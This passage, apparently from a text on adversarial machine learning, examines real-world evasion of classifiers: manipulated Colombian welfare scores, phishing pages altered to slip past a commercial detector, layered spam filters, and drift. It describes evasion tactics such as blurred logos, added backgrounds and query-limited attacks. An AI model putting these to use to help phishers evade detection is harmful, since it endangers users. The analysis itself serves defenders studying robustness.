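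When Camacho and Conover recalculated families' scores from the recorded answers, the drop at the cutoff of 47 remained. Most of the manipulation that got families below the cutoff must therefore have changed the answers and not just the final score. The formula and the cutoff did not change, so these were crossings of the boundary.

Some of the answers were altered crudely. Camacho and Conover flagged about 415,000 people in municipalities where an unusually high share of the families interviewed in a given month had nearly identical answers. Of these people, 97% had scores below 47, compared with 50% of people in the 1993 survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. In one municipality, about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods were recorded as interviewed on a single day, all with a score of 31. That is 16 points below the cutoff, so whoever entered the answers was not trying to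 make the smallest change that would bring the score below it. An investigator who examined only scores close to 47 would have missed these cases.

Camacho and Conover attribute much of the manipulation to local politicians looking for votes. They found that the drop at 47 in the six months before an election was larger in municipalities with closer mayoral contests, but found no significant relationship in two earlier periods. The main comparison has only 132 observations, so it is weaker evidence than the drop itself. Households also adjusted their own answers. Bottia, Cardona-Sosa and Medina (2012) estimate that nearly a fifth of the people receiving the health subsidy were ineligible and got it this way.

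Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had altered scores, about a third of the number who should have qualified. In 2003 the government introduced a new questionnaire with a secret formula, which both moved the boundary and hid it. According to Notas de Política, a policy series from the Universidad de los Andes, the two versions of the index are not directly comparable. A change in the share of eligible families between the versions would therefore not measure how much manipulation had stopped.

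### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

Colombian officials had the exact formula, which attackers of commercial systems usually lack. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that resulted from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the company's detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to review by hand.

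Apruzzese and colleagues describe these pages as close to the decision boundary, presumably referring to the detector's score and not to distance from the boundary. The vast majority of the pages were unlike anything in the training set, so the detector may have been uncertain about them even if nobody had tried to evade it.

Among the remaining pages, the researchers examined a small subset for signs of evasion. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, report that this work found 100 adversarial pages, with changes such as blurry logos and added background patterns. Apruzzese and colleagues note that such techniques have been known for decades. None of them requires a gradient. The pages alone do not prove intent, since a blurry logo could also result from careless copying.

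Yuan and colleagues call all 9,000 pages false negatives, meaning phishing pages that the detector passed as legitimate. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the detector as "uncertain" about them. If an expert catches an uncertain page in time, the attack has failed, so the number of successful evasions may be lower than 9,000.

A phishing page that evades the detector succeeds only if it also fools a person. Yuan and colleagues tested this with 470 participants, half of whom saw ordinary phishing pages and half adversarial ones, both mixed with legitimate pages. Participants recognised the adversarial pages from the company's data more easily than ordinary phishing pages. The researchers also made four kinds of adversarial page, and three fooled participants about as often as ordinary phishing did. Participants knew they were looking for phishing, so people would probably be worse at spotting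 it in everyday life.

People noticed added typing errors more often than other changes to the pages. They tended to overlook a new background image, although it changes much more of the page's appearance. A limit on the l2 or l-infinity norm would therefore be a poor guide to which changes a phisher can make without people noticing.

### Spam and malware filters

Facebook filters spam through several layers in sequence. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, including a Meta employee, the first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Every layer combines machine learning with other techniques. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, but few events reach it. The final decision draws on several layers and is not instant.

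A spammer has to get past all of these layers. An input just across the deep network's boundary may never reach the network, so the distance to that boundary is a poor measure of how hard it is to get spam onto the site.

Attackers can use expertise to make up for missing information about a classifier. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on expertise. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team submitted first, which suggests that extra time can reduce the number of queries needed.

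Cost also affects which attacks criminals choose. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks without a recognisable common mark, not finding an adversarial example. He also asked why defenders should prioritise adversarial examples when many other, more common attacks already get past detection.

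Researchers have continued to test deployed malware detectors with stronger methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to guide its search for changes, and reports diminishing returns from trying more candidates at each step. It notes that real adversaries may not use gradients, but could try random changes and keep the best ones. The researchers carried out the attack themselves, so it is evidence of what is possible against such a detector rather than of what criminals do.

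### Changes that nobody intended

Classifiers also tend to become less accurate over time without an attacker, because the data change. Researchers call this concept drift. A phishing detector that compares pages with stored company logos can go out of date when companies redesign their logos. In the Colombian surveys, the inputs themselves changed naturally. Scores rose as the economy grew between 1993 and 2003, without clustering at the cutoff.

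A fall in accuracy does not reveal what kind of change has occurred. Take the example with normal classes at −1 and +1 and the boundary at 0, where accuracy is 84.1%. Three quite different changes reduce it to 73.9%:

| Change | Accuracy with the old boundary | Best boundary afterwards | Accuracy with the best boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new cases lie at −0.52 or +0.52, with the old odds for each label | 73.9% | 0 | 73.9% |
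| A new sensor makes every reading 1 lower | 73.9% | −1 | 84.1% |
| Attackers make every positive case 0.65 lower | 73.9% | −0.325 | 75.0% |

In the first row, the cases have become harder, but no other boundary would do better than the old one, so retraining cannot help without additional measurements. In the second row, many positive cases have crossed the old boundary because the sensor changed, and moving the boundary to −1 fully restores accuracy. In the third row, moving the boundary helps a little, but the attackers can respond by lowering their cases further.

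The error rate alone cannot distinguish these situations. To separate the first row from the second, developers can label a sample of recent inputs, fit a new boundary and check whether it does better than the old one on further labelled inputs. If they suspect a new camera or scanner is the cause, they can measure the same objects with both devices and see which readings cross the boundary. Detecting deliberate changes may require a comparison group with no reason to manipulate its inputs, such as the household surveys provided in Colombia.

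### Missing cases and unknown distances

Records from classifiers in use leave out many important cases. Experts reviewed the 9,000 phishing pages because the detector was uncertain about them. A carefully optimised attack could push a page so far past the boundary that the detector would confidently call it legitimate, and that page would not be in this sample. The absence of gradient-based attacks from the reviewed pages is therefore only weak evidence that nobody uses them. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

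Failed attempts are also hard to count. A spammer whose post disappears may give up or try again from another account, and the record may not link the two attempts. Without a count of failures, researchers cannot calculate a success rate.

Researchers can rarely measure boundary distances either, because doing so requires the original input as well as the classifier. In the Colombian case, the formula is known, but the true answers are unknown for families whose records were altered. A phishing page may never have had an unaltered version, since its creator may have included the blurry logo from the start.

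The Colombian case is the closest of these to a worst-case perturbation, because the officials knew the formula and which way to move the inputs. But they were not limited to small changes, as the families with a score of 31 show. The phishers probably had much less information, and their changes were often large enough to see. A new background image could still fool a classifier with high robust accuracy against pixel changes of 8/255, because the image can change pixels by far more than that. Low robust accuracy is also not a measure of how many phishing pages get through, because an attacker may be unable to find the small changes that would work.
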